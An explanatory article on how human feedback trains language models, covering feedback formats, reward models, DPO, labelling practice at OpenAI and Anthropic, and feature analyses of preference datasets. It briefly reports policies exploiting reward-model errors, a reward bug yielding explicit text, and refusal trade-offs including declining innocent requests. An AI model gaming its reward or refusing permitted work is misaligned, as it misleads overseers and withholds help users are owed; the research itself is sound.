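# Human feedback for training language models: what the data captures and how its format shapes behaviour

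## How does a human judgement become a training signal?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A language model is a program that continues text, and in its first and longest stage of training it learns to predict the next word in material taken largely from the internet. Predicting the next word well is a different goal from answering questions usefully or safely, so developers use RLHF with the aim of making the answers more useful and safe. People judge a sample of the model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the developer adjusts the language model until the second model gives its answers high scores.

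Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games and later applied it to text summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail how OpenAI then used it to train InstructGPT, a general assistant. Labellers, people hired to judge answers for a dataset, preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

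As a preliminary step, developers ask people to write ideal answers for the model to copy. But good written answers are expensive. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) also point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is often no single correct answer to copy. Most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one.

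A developer collects human judgements through a feedback format, which sets the question, the permitted replies and when to ask it. Each format records only part of what a person thinks of an answer, and later training steps cannot recover the rest.

### One prompt and two answers

Liu and colleagues use an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on answers from many language models. The prompt, meaning the text a user types in, is a question about who the South African president is. A model called Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, so the user should check a recent source. The person judging preferred GPT-4's answer, so the dataset gains an entry with the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. The entry does not show whether the person chose GPT-4's answer for the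 name, the greater length or the advice to check.

In a developer's own pipeline, the answers usually come from the model in training. InstructGPT's labellers first wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate about 13,000 of these prompt-and-answer pairs. The resulting model served as the starting point. A language model picks its words with some randomness, so the same prompt gives a different answer on each run, and the developer can sample as many candidates as the labellers have time to read.

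Ouyang and colleagues asked their labellers to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36, so a labeller produces many comparisons after reading one prompt. The extra pairs add less information than their number suggests, since they all concern the same few answers. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one pool, a single pass through the data made the reward model overfit, meaning that it fitted its training examples too closely to do well on new ones. Putting all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step solved the problem.

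### From choices to scores

The reward model is the predictor of human judgements. It is typically a copy of the language model in which a new final layer produces a single number in place of word probabilities. It takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a score. To fit the scores to comparisons, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 that ties the chance of an answer being chosen to the difference between two scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B, then

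P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer a score of 2 and the Zuma answer a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a 73% chance that a labeller chooses the Ramaphosa answer. The loss, which training tries to minimise, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's actual choice. It is −log(0.73), or 0.31, if the labeller chose the Ramaphosa answer, and −log(0.27), or 1.31, if they chose the Zuma answer. The less expected Zuma choice also changes the scores more, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of 0.73, compared with 0.27 for the Ramaphosa choice.

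Over many comparisons, the score differences settle at values that match how often labellers choose one kind of answer over another. A difference of 1 means labellers choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, a difference of 2 means 88%, and 3 means 95%. These figures measure how predictable the choice is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) distinguishes this from how much better one answer is than the other.

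Adding 5 to both scores, making them 7 and 6 instead of 2 and 1, leaves the 73% and the losses unchanged. A score from such a reward model therefore has no natural zero, and a high score does not show that an answer is good in absolute terms. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero themselves by shifting all scores so that the answers written by labellers averaged 0. The comparison data is also relative, as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, because a chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong.

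Some interfaces let labellers mark two answers as "equally good" or "incomparable" instead of choosing one. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), developers commonly count "equally good" as half a vote for each answer, which pulls the two scores together, and drop "incomparable" pairs from the data.

Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict labellers' choices. They divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by labellers in the fifth. Two labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the models predicted a labeller's choice almost as well as another labeller's choice would.

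### From scores to behaviour

Once the reward model exists, training can continue without human judges. The language model answers a new set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of high-scoring answers. InstructGPT was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far the model can change in one update.

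The reward model is a rough guide, and it is least reliable on answers unlike any that labellers saw. A language model that chases its scores without restraint tends to drift towards such answers and to exploit the errors it finds there. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

adjusted reward = r(answer) − β × log(probability now / probability at the start)

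Averaged over answers, the penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The number β sets the penalty's strength. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to give the Ramaphosa and the Zuma answer, and the Ramaphosa answer scores 1 point higher. With β at 1, training would ideally produce a model that favours the Ramaphosa answer by 2.7 to 1. With β at 0.5 the odds are 7.4 to 1, and with β at 0.1 they are about 22,000 to 1. A modest regularity in labellers' choices can therefore become near-certain behaviour if β, which labellers never see, is small.

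Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model. The formula that turns scores into ideal probabilities can be inverted to recover scores from probabilities. An answer's implied score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its starting probability, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Both answers share the prompt, so the constant cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. A developer can therefore put the implied scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Before training, the model is identical to its starting point, so every implied score difference is 0, every forecast is 50% and every loss is 0.69. Training lowers the loss by making chosen answers more likely, relative to the start, than rejected ones.

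Standard DPO trains on a stored set of answers and does not sample new ones during training, so it is sensitive to what that set contains. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports that the quality of the chosen answers affects the result much more than the quality of the rejected ones.

Best-of-n selection leaves the language model unchanged. When a user sends a prompt, the system samples n answers, scores them with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. Each reply therefore takes roughly n times as much computation. Only the order of the scores matters, so multiplying them all by ten wouldn't change which answer the system returns. In reinforcement learning, the larger differences between scores would outweigh the penalty unless β were also multiplied by ten.

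### Ratings and thumbs

A rating is a score that a person gives to one answer on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7. It can serve as a regression target, which is a number that the reward model is trained to reproduce. If a labeller gives the Ramaphosa answer 6 and the reward model returns 4, the usual loss is the squared difference, which is 4, and training moves the output towards 6. This loss fixes the zero point of the reward model's scale, so adding 5 to a correct output of 6 would raise the loss from 0 to 25.

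Kaufmann and colleagues observe that a person rating a single answer on a fixed scale has no reference point, so they must keep their own ratings consistent, with a 5 meaning the same in the afternoon as it did in the morning. In a comparison, the other answer serves as the reference point.

Many developers collect ratings and then convert them to comparisons. Lambert describes the procedure behind UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, as pairing the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. A Bradley-Terry reward model then treats a pair rated 7 and 6 the same as a pair rated 7 and 1.

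A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a rating with two values, so it suits classification. *DMA* (2025) describes a system that retrieves documents before it answers. A thumbs-up on a retrieved passage becomes a 1 and a thumbs-down becomes a 0, and a model learns to predict which rating a passage will get. Optional weights between 0 and 1 reduce the influence of votes that seem unreliable. For whole answers, Lambert points to Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which trains a language model on single good-or-bad labels without needing pairs of answers.

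### The main formats

| Format | What the person gives | What it records | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | A choice between two answers to one prompt, sometimes with a tie option | Which answer is better on the stated criterion | Whether either is good; the reason; usually the size of the difference |
| Ranking | An order over several answers | The direction of every pair in the list | The distances between places; the reason |
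| Rating | A score for one answer | A level of quality on a fixed scale | Differences too small for the scale; the reason |
| Thumbs | Up or down on one answer | Whether that person approved | Degree; the reason; the views of everyone who pressed nothing |
| Labels for named rules | Yes or no for each rule, such as "gives harmful advice" | Which stated rule an answer breaks | Faults that no rule covers; how to weigh one rule against another |
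| Correction | An edited answer, or a message stating what should change | What a better answer would contain | Other acceptable answers; how bad the original was |
| Written feedback | A comment or reason in the person's own words | Reasons, including ones the developer did not foresee | A ready-made number; whatever the writer left unsaid |

Annotators often give feedback in several formats on the same screen. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings, an overall rating from 1 to 7, and eleven yes-or-no labels, including whether an answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected class. The loss for their reward model used only the comparisons from the rankings.

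Corrections and written feedback must be converted into a form that a model can be trained on. A developer can treat an edited answer as preferred to the original, but written comments are harder to convert. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) covers feedback that users give unprompted in the middle of a chat, and sorts it into praise and four kinds of complaint: repeating or rephrasing the request, pointing out a fault with a correction, pointing one out without a correction, and asking for clarification. Some of these messages expressed a personal preference. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, training on that correction would teach the model to give everyone vegan recipes. The researchers used a second language model to filter out such cases, so the training data depends on how that model interprets each comment.

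### Three choices behind every dataset

Building a preference dataset means choosing which prompts to include, which candidate answers to show and which human judgements between those answers to collect as labels. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied each choice while holding the others fixed, training an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and measuring it on six benchmarks. Better selection of answer pairs added 2.46 points to the average score, a better labelling procedure 1.78 and better selection of prompts 1.07. Two datasets labelled by the same rules can therefore improve a model by quite different amounts. The labels came from other language models, so the experiment cannot show how much the choice of format matters when people do the judging.

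The prompts determine which situations people judge. InstructGPT's prompts came mostly from customers trying out OpenAI's models on a test page, and nearly half were requests to generate a piece of text. Yes-or-no labels recorded whether an answer contained sexual content, violence or harmful advice, but so few answers to these prompts did that Ouyang and colleagues could not find statistically significant differences between their models on these labels.

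A labeller can only express preferences about ways in which the candidate answers differ. Lambert advises collecting judgements on answers from the model being trained or a closely related one, since models answer differently and a reward model works best on the kind of answer it was trained on. But he and colleagues got their best results by mixing the model's own answers with those of other models, so this may not be a strict rule.

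Labels depend on the question labellers are asked and on how the developer processes their replies. An early interface at the AI company Anthropic let labellers mark their preference between two answers on an eight-point scale, from strongly favouring one to strongly favouring the other. Lambert reports that the developers reduced each mark to a choice between the two answers before training the reward model.

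## What do developers ask labellers to judge, and do the labels follow?

Developers use written instructions, worked examples and feedback on early choices to tell labellers what to look for. The reward model learns only from labellers' choices, so an instruction changes the model only if labellers act on it. Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic published enough about four projects to compare what researchers wanted with what labellers chose.

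### How labels taught a model to copy

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Labellers from the data company Scale AI saw four summaries of a text and picked the best. The researchers told them that a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, and that a summary was bad if it included information that wasn't in the text. The instructions did not mention copying.

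After training on 60,000 of these choices, the model copied whole sentences from Reddit posts 71% of the time and from news articles 98% of the time. Labellers preferred its summaries to ones written by people for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the articles.

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries per dataset from each model. They judged 26 and 29 to be accurate for the model trained on human feedback, against 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. If this explanation is right, the labellers followed their instructions, but the instructions were incomplete. The other explanation is that some labellers chose copied sentences because they are quick to check against the source, which let them get through more work. In support of this, labellers preferred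 the first three sentences of a Reddit post to a human-written summary 97% of the time.

Labels went into training almost as soon as they arrived, so by the time Scale identified a careless labeller, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices.

In a separate task from the same project, labellers chose the happiest continuation of a story and were told never to pick sexually explicit text. A programming error then reversed the reward, and the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening. The labellers had evidently followed the rule, and the reward model had learned it.

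### The 2020 correction

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to summaries and supervised labellers much more closely. They collected labels in large batches, which left time to check them. During paid training, they sometimes told new labellers straight away which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They kept the labellers who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Before comparing two summaries, labellers wrote down what they thought each one meant without reading the original post, which exposed ambiguities. Labellers could raise hard cases in a shared chat room, during office hours or on video calls.

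In 2020, labellers made the same choice as the researchers on 77% of one set of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. In 2019, labellers and researchers had agreed on 38% or 46% of Reddit summaries (the appendix and the main text give different figures). The raw percentages are not directly comparable, because random picking gives 25% agreement with the four options used in 2019 and 50% with the two used in 2020. Measured as a share of the distance from chance to perfect agreement, labellers' agreement with researchers rose from between 17% and 28% to 54%. Agreement among the researchers hardly changed on this measure, from 48% to 46%, so the improvement probably came from the labellers rather than from an easier task.

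Copying also became less of a problem. Stiennon and colleagues found that 46% of the word pairs in summaries from their larger model trained on human feedback also appeared, in the same order, in the post, compared with 49% for a model of the same size trained only to imitate human-written summaries. But better labels don't explain all of the improvement, because the new model was nearly nine times as large as the old one and started from a model that had already learned to imitate human summaries. In 2019, starting from such a model had been enough to cut whole-sentence copying to 6% on Reddit posts and 30% on news articles.

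Labellers' verdicts on plain extracts are better evidence, because no trained model is involved. The 2019 labellers had overwhelmingly preferred extracts from Reddit posts, while the 2020 labellers gave them low marks, although the researchers had also filtered the Reddit data for quality by then. For news articles, these trained labellers still preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summary, by 6.23 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale. The researchers examined the 20 cases with the widest gaps and agreed with the labellers. Thirteen of the human-written summaries left out a key point, and ten added information that wasn't in the article. Some of the 2019 labelling that looked careless may therefore have been a fair judgement of poor summaries.

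### InstructGPT's two sets of priorities

InstructGPT's labellers had a much wider job, since customers' prompts could ask for almost anything. Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to select about 40 contractors, hired through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. They also named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies.

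During the project, the researchers revised passages in the instructions that confused people, and added or dropped questions as they worked out what they wanted to measure. At one stage labellers marked whether an answer was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped that question because it required too much guesswork about how someone would use the text, and asked instead about narrower features such as violent content.

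Labellers were also given different priorities for training and evaluation. When they produced the training data, their instructions put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations, their instructions put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". A labeller could therefore prefer an answer that complied with a harmful request during training and mark the same answer down in the evaluation.

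The researchers did not put harmlessness first in training because they would have had to teach the model to refuse some requests. Suitable refusals vary by product, and a model that learns to refuse may also turn down innocent requests, so they left the problem for later work. As a result, InstructGPT followed most instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When prompted to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. The labels followed the training instructions, which differed from the researchers' stated aim.

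Labellers can also follow an instruction further than the researchers intended. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts. InstructGPT's answer to a question about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed was that nobody can accurately predict the outcome, and it listed factors such as the density of the cannonball. The researchers suspect that the instruction was partly responsible, but they did not test this by training a model without it.

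Screening labellers did not make them agree more often. Labellers who had not taken the screening test, hired through the same suppliers, agreed with each other 77% of the time, compared with 73% for those who had. Both groups preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate.

### Anthropic's reliance on intuition

Anthropic's researchers deliberately said less. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out to test a training method and not to define good behaviour, so they largely let labellers decide what "helpful" meant. Labellers chatted with a model about any task they liked, saw two replies at each turn and chose the more helpful and honest one. (For a separate dataset, they chose the more harmful reply.)

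The team looked at the most active labellers, roughly 20 of whom had supplied about 80% of the data, and selected them mainly by how varied and sophisticated their conversations were, not by how well their choices matched the researchers'. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and raised interesting subjects would also judge the replies well.

When researchers later checked about 320 comparisons, they agreed with the labellers on about 63%, which Bai and colleagues call poor. That is 26% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, close to the top of the range for the 2019 summaries. The sample may have been unusually hard, because the reward model also did several percentage points worse on it than on the full test set.

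Labellers had some written guidance. One page of examples included a user asking the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. It described a reply with an exact fare as terrible, because the assistant could not know the fare. The page also included a warning that the model invented websites and statistics, and a request to check claims that cited something specific. Bai and colleagues had not expected much fact-checking, but labellers often preferred replies with web links that did not work, even though a dead link is about the easiest falsehood to catch.

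The reward model had a similar weakness. In one test, it strongly preferred a confident, well-written explanation of how US presidential elections work, which contained mistakes, to a reply that admitted not knowing. Researchers had written both replies, but the reward model had been trained only on text from models, so unfamiliar material may account for part of the error.

### The case for loose instructions

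Bai and colleagues argue that human feedback is most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to write down. A detailed rulebook would replace those intuitions with the researchers' attempt to describe them. They also expected a large, varied dataset to be about as cost-effective as a smaller one with stricter checks.

Agreement can also be a misleading measure of quality in open conversation. When the team had labellers review each other's work, those who often discussed difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores because it was harder to choose between the replies. A developer who dismissed people for low agreement could lose the labellers who ask the most demanding questions.

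Bai and colleagues also say that researchers should not be the only people to decide how an assistant behaves. They suggest that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could build a shared dataset. Leaving the definition to labellers means that researchers don't set it, but it does not give the wider public a say.

The results partly support this approach. Anthropic's reward model picked the intended answer in 86% of the comparisons its researchers had prepared to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Another team had reported that humans averaged 75% on the same set. Despite supervising their labellers, Stiennon and colleagues found that removing those who agreed least with the researchers did not improve their reward model, and that removing low-confidence choices made it worse.

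Noisy labels can still be useful because mistakes in different directions tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but mistakes that most labellers share, such as trusting a plausible link, do not. The researchers hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd", but about 20 people did most of the labelling, and so small a group offers limited protection against shared habits.

### What outsiders can check

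Even a perfect match between labels and instructions would leave other premises open. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, list ten on which the method depends. Four are assumptions inherited from theory:

- People have preferences and goals.
- Numbers can capture all of them.
- A higher reward score means better behaviour.
- The problem of maximising reward has a best solution.

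The other six, which they call presumptions, come from common practice:

- Developers can reach that solution with limited data in complex settings.
- Reward scores remain a sound target even though people's preferences shift with time and context.
- Choices between pairs of answers are an adequate basis for human values.
- A single model can represent many people by combining their preferences.
- The collected data is the only source of the preferences in the model.
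- Training draws out people's preferences evenly.

The 2019 summaries show that a model's preferences can come from the starting model as well as from the collected data. Two models trained with the same instructions and the same number of labels copied at very different rates, because one had first learned to imitate human summaries and the other had not.

Lambert and colleagues also ask whether paid labellers follow their instructions or their own values. They recommend that developers compare the trained model with the written instructions to see whether it changed in the intended direction. To do this, an outsider would need the instructions, the labels and the model. Reward models would help too, but Lambert and colleagues noted in 2023 that developers usually had not released them. Lambert's textbook reports that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data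 and an account of how the developer collected it. The largest recent human datasets released for models come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer project.

Published instructions can also mislead readers. InstructGPT's are a popular example, but the excerpt that Ouyang and colleagues print for judging responses to customers' prompts comes from the final evaluations. A reader who mistook it for the training guide would wrongly conclude that the model had learned from people who put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

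### What human labels are for now

Developers no longer depend on people for every comparison. According to Lambert's textbook, many teams new to RLHF skip human labels and use judgements from other AI models or a ready-made reward model. For some tasks, a program can build the comparison. In mathematics, it can label a correct solution as better than an incorrect one. For a poem in which every sentence must start with "g", a developer can generate one poem with the rule in the prompt and another without it, and label the first as better. These methods work less well for qualities like clarity or tone, where human and AI judges are the main options.

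People still supply preference labels, and professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular models. Lambert says nobody knows the balance of human and AI judgements in the latest models. Much of the other human work now goes into writing prompts and into tasks at the limit of what models can do. Some companies also collect comparisons from their users, either to train later models or only to evaluate them.

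Commercial labelling today resembles OpenAI's supervised projects more than Anthropic's early reliance on intuition. The developer and a data supplier first agree on long instructions that set priorities and cover awkward cases. In Lambert's example, a contract worth about $500,000 runs for six weeks with weekly deliveries. The early weeks are for adjusting the instructions and methods, and the developer expects to throw away more of the data from those weeks. By the fourth or fifth week, the labels should be visibly improving the model, but they don't always. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that no final model used.

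## What do preference datasets turn out to contain?

Written instructions record what a developer wanted from labellers, but researchers have to examine the comparisons to learn what labellers chose. A large dataset holds too many comparisons for anyone to read, and a reward model can predict the choices but doesn't explain them. Since 2024, several teams have built methods that summarise a preference dataset as a list of plain-English features, such as "uses emojis" or "refuses the request", and estimate how often labellers choose answers with each feature.

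### Where the comparisons come from

Most of this work uses the same few public datasets. Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, is a website where visitors type any prompt, read answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rank models, and releases some of the votes for others to study or train on. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) reports that more than a quarter of a sample of 18,000 comparisons concerned engineering and technology.

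Liu and colleagues say PRISM, a more focused dataset, includes answers from 21 language models and covers 1,500 people from 75 countries, with details about each person so that researchers can study how preferences vary. Participants wrote their own prompts, and the organisers encouraged them to raise contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. According to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), the model that won the first round supplied all the candidate answers for the rest of the conversation.

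Labellers for a third dataset, Community Alignment, were given the same instruction as PRISM's participants, to start conversations about values. But every answer came from a single model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which was prompted to write four answers that expressed diverse values.

The fourth is HH-RLHF, the public release of Anthropic's helpfulness and harm comparisons. In the harm comparisons, labellers picked the more harmful reply, and the other reply counts as the preferred one.

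### From answer pairs to named features

In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026, first released in October 2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues analysed these four datasets, as well as votes on Reddit comments and two collections built for training. They left out questions with a single correct answer, such as mathematics and coding problems, so their results concern matters of judgement.

The researchers first compute an embedding of each answer, which is a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the answer's meaning. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The researchers then subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. This largely cancels out whatever the two answers have in common, and the result represents how they differ.

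Readers can't interpret the individual numbers in that result, so the researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct the list from a few building blocks called features. They use 32 features for each dataset, and on average only about four are active for any one pair. A feature is positive if answer A shows it more, negative if answer B does, and zero if it does not distinguish them. For example, suppose one answer to "Is a hot dog a sandwich?" says yes, and the other says, with an emoji, that it depends on your beliefs. The network might represent this pair with one feature for emojis and another for considering both sides.

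The researchers name each feature by showing GPT-5 five pairs in which the feature has a large value and asking what distinguishes the answers. A smaller model then applies the proposed name to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these judgements correlate significantly with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features pass.

The last step brings in the human choices. For each feature, the researchers fit this formula:

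P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × feature + c × length difference)))

It has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula, with the feature and the difference in word count replacing the difference in score. Because the formula includes length, b measures how the feature relates to winning among pairs with the same length difference. The researchers convert b into a change in win rate, which is an answer's chance of winning when it has the feature minus its chance when the other answer has it. If the change is −31 points, the answer with the feature wins roughly 35% of the time and the other answer roughly 65%.

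### How good are the summaries?

Movva and colleagues compared how well the features and a reward model predicted choices. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. Averaged across five datasets, the features captured 67% of the reward model's gain over guessing. The share was 93% for Chatbot Arena and 77% for PRISM, but only 30% for Anthropic's data. A short list of features summarises Chatbot Arena well but leaves out most of what a reward model can learn from Anthropic's labellers. The low share for Anthropic's data may be partly because the features describe the answers without the prompt. When the researchers added information about how each answer related to its prompt, prediction improved more on Anthropic's data than on average.

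Some Community Alignment labellers explained their choices in writing, which the method did not use. GPT-5 judged that the explanation mentioned at least one of the pair's four active features in 60.4% of 5,000 cases, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. GPT-5 was instructed to ignore the direction of the preference, so praise for a list would count as a match for a feature about avoiding lists. The result suggests that the method often identifies the subject a labeller had in mind, but it doesn't test whether the method gets the direction right.

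### Answers limit what labels can reveal

Finding and naming the features requires no labels. These steps reveal a dataset's measurable preferences, which are the features on which the paired answers differ. If both answers in every pair express secular values, no number of labels can show whether people prefer secular or traditional values.

In PRISM, answers differ mostly in tone and in whether the model engages with the question. Asked about abortion, one model gives substantive information and another declines to answer. In Community Alignment, the style is fairly consistent but the content varies. Answers recommend luxury or budget options, offer practical steps or advice about mindset, and take an optimistic or critical view. Movva and colleagues think this is probably because PRISM drew on 21 models that tend to respond differently, while Community Alignment prompted one model to express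 different values. The datasets also had different participants, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, a developer can check how a new set of answers varies before paying anyone to label them.

Prompts also limit what a dataset can show. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines conversations in which the user makes a claim. In Anthropic's data these claims are mostly about facts, while Community Alignment has more claims about morality, relationships and how users see themselves. Chatbot Arena has more invalid claims than Anthropic's data. If users rarely say anything false, the dataset contains little evidence of whether people like being corrected.

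### What people chose

Expressed preferences are the features that predict which answer people chose. Preferences for direct, relevant answers and for structured layouts over plain paragraphs recur across the datasets, but most others are specific to one dataset. The table gives examples from Movva and colleagues, with length held constant.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
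|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Anthropic's data | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| Anthropic's data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| Anthropic's data | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
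| PRISM | Neutral tone without partisan language | +9 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Direct, practical suggestions | +36 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | −48 |
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 |
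| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |

The penalty for refusing is the largest effect in Chatbot Arena. Movva and colleagues read the pairs where this feature was strongest and found that one model had usually refused a toxic request while the other had complied. Voters almost always chose the one that complied, but that doesn't always mean they voted for something dangerous. Some of the requests were for sexual content that most developers would want a model to decline. Another was for a darkly comic interview with a plane-crash survivor who appears to have eaten the other passengers, and some readers would consider refusing that excessive.

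Anthropic's labellers penalised responses that expressed uncertainty, which may be reasonable when a direct answer was possible. But a reward model could learn that admitting uncertainty is always bad. Movva and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that training on Anthropic's data makes models overconfident.

The sustainability result shows how easy it is to misread a feature. About 75% of Community Alignment's labellers described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so general hostility to environmental causes is an unlikely explanation. The examples suggest that labellers simply disliked irrelevant mentions of sustainability. The model was instructed to express diverse values, and it sometimes did so where they had no bearing on the question. When a user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, for example, the rejected answer recommended renting or buying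 second-hand to protect the environment. A reward model trained on these choices might also give lower scores to answers that mention sustainability when the question is about energy policy.

### Conflicts between datasets

Movva and colleagues compared preferences across datasets by having GPT-5-mini check 10,000 pairs from each for the same features. The preferences in Chatbot Arena and Reddit were often the opposite of those in the other three datasets. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on both sites but less likely in Anthropic's data. An informal tone also helped in Chatbot Arena, but in PRISM it had the largest negative effect of any feature tested.

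Developers often mix datasets for training, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough estimate of the effect when those datasets conflict. In Chatbot Arena, a refusal wins about 35% of the pairs in which only one answer refuses. In Anthropic's data, refusing a violent or illegal request wins about 57%. In an equal mix of such pairs, refusals would win about 46%. A reward model that could not distinguish the two sources would score refusals 0.17 below compliance, a weak preference found in neither dataset. The score would be 0.64 below compliance on Chatbot Arena alone and 0.28 above on Anthropic's data alone. In practice, the prompts partly reveal the source, so the outcome is harder to predict.

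*Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) reports experiments that varied how much preferences about different aspects of answer quality conflicted. As conflict increased, models trained with DPO on all the data became much worse, while models trained on a selected subset did not. These experiments don't reproduce the clash over refusals, but they show that adding more comparisons can make a model worse.

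### Changing 1,000 labels

Movva and colleagues also tested whether correcting a small number of labels would change what a reward model learns. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on Chatbot Arena votes and tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, which measures how often a reward model gives the best answer the highest score. The model scored 8.9%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so it had learned to favour unsafe answers. The researchers then swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. After training on the altered data, the model scored 46.2% on the safety questions, and its scores on other skills, such as mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

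The researchers tested only the reward model and did not train a language model with the new scores. A reward model that is wrong on more than half of the safety questions would still be a poor guide. The altered dataset also replaces the voters' choices in those 1,000 pairs with the researchers' view of safety. Many developers would want that, but it is a decision about values as well as a way of cleaning data.

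The same swaps would change Chatbot Arena's rankings. Of 30 models, 16 would move by at least 50 points on the site's rating scale, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would gain 112.

### Asking a language model for the rules

Constitutional AI is a training method in which a language model judges answers by a written list of principles. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) instead infer the principles from human judgements. They show a language model a pair of answers and the human choice, and ask it to propose rules that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". They group similar rules, keep one from each group, and have a model apply each remaining rule to the dataset. They then keep the rules that are relevant to at least 10% of the pairs and agree with more choices than they contradict.

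One test reversed every label in the AlpacaEval dataset, so that the worse answer usually won. GPT-4o's choices matched 34% of the reversed labels when it was prompted simply to choose the better answer, and 61% when it was given a list of rules extracted from other reversed pairs. The rules therefore contained information about the data that GPT-4o would not have supplied by default.

Movva and colleagues compared the two methods by taking the top ten features from each on five datasets. With length held constant, 43 of the 50 features from their method significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI tended to produce general rules, such as answering with creativity and clarity, and missed the Chatbot Arena voters' preference for unsafe answers. But it did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harm, so a developer could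 reasonably use both methods. When both sets of features were in the same formula on that dataset, eight of its ten features remained significant, compared with four of Movva and colleagues' ten.

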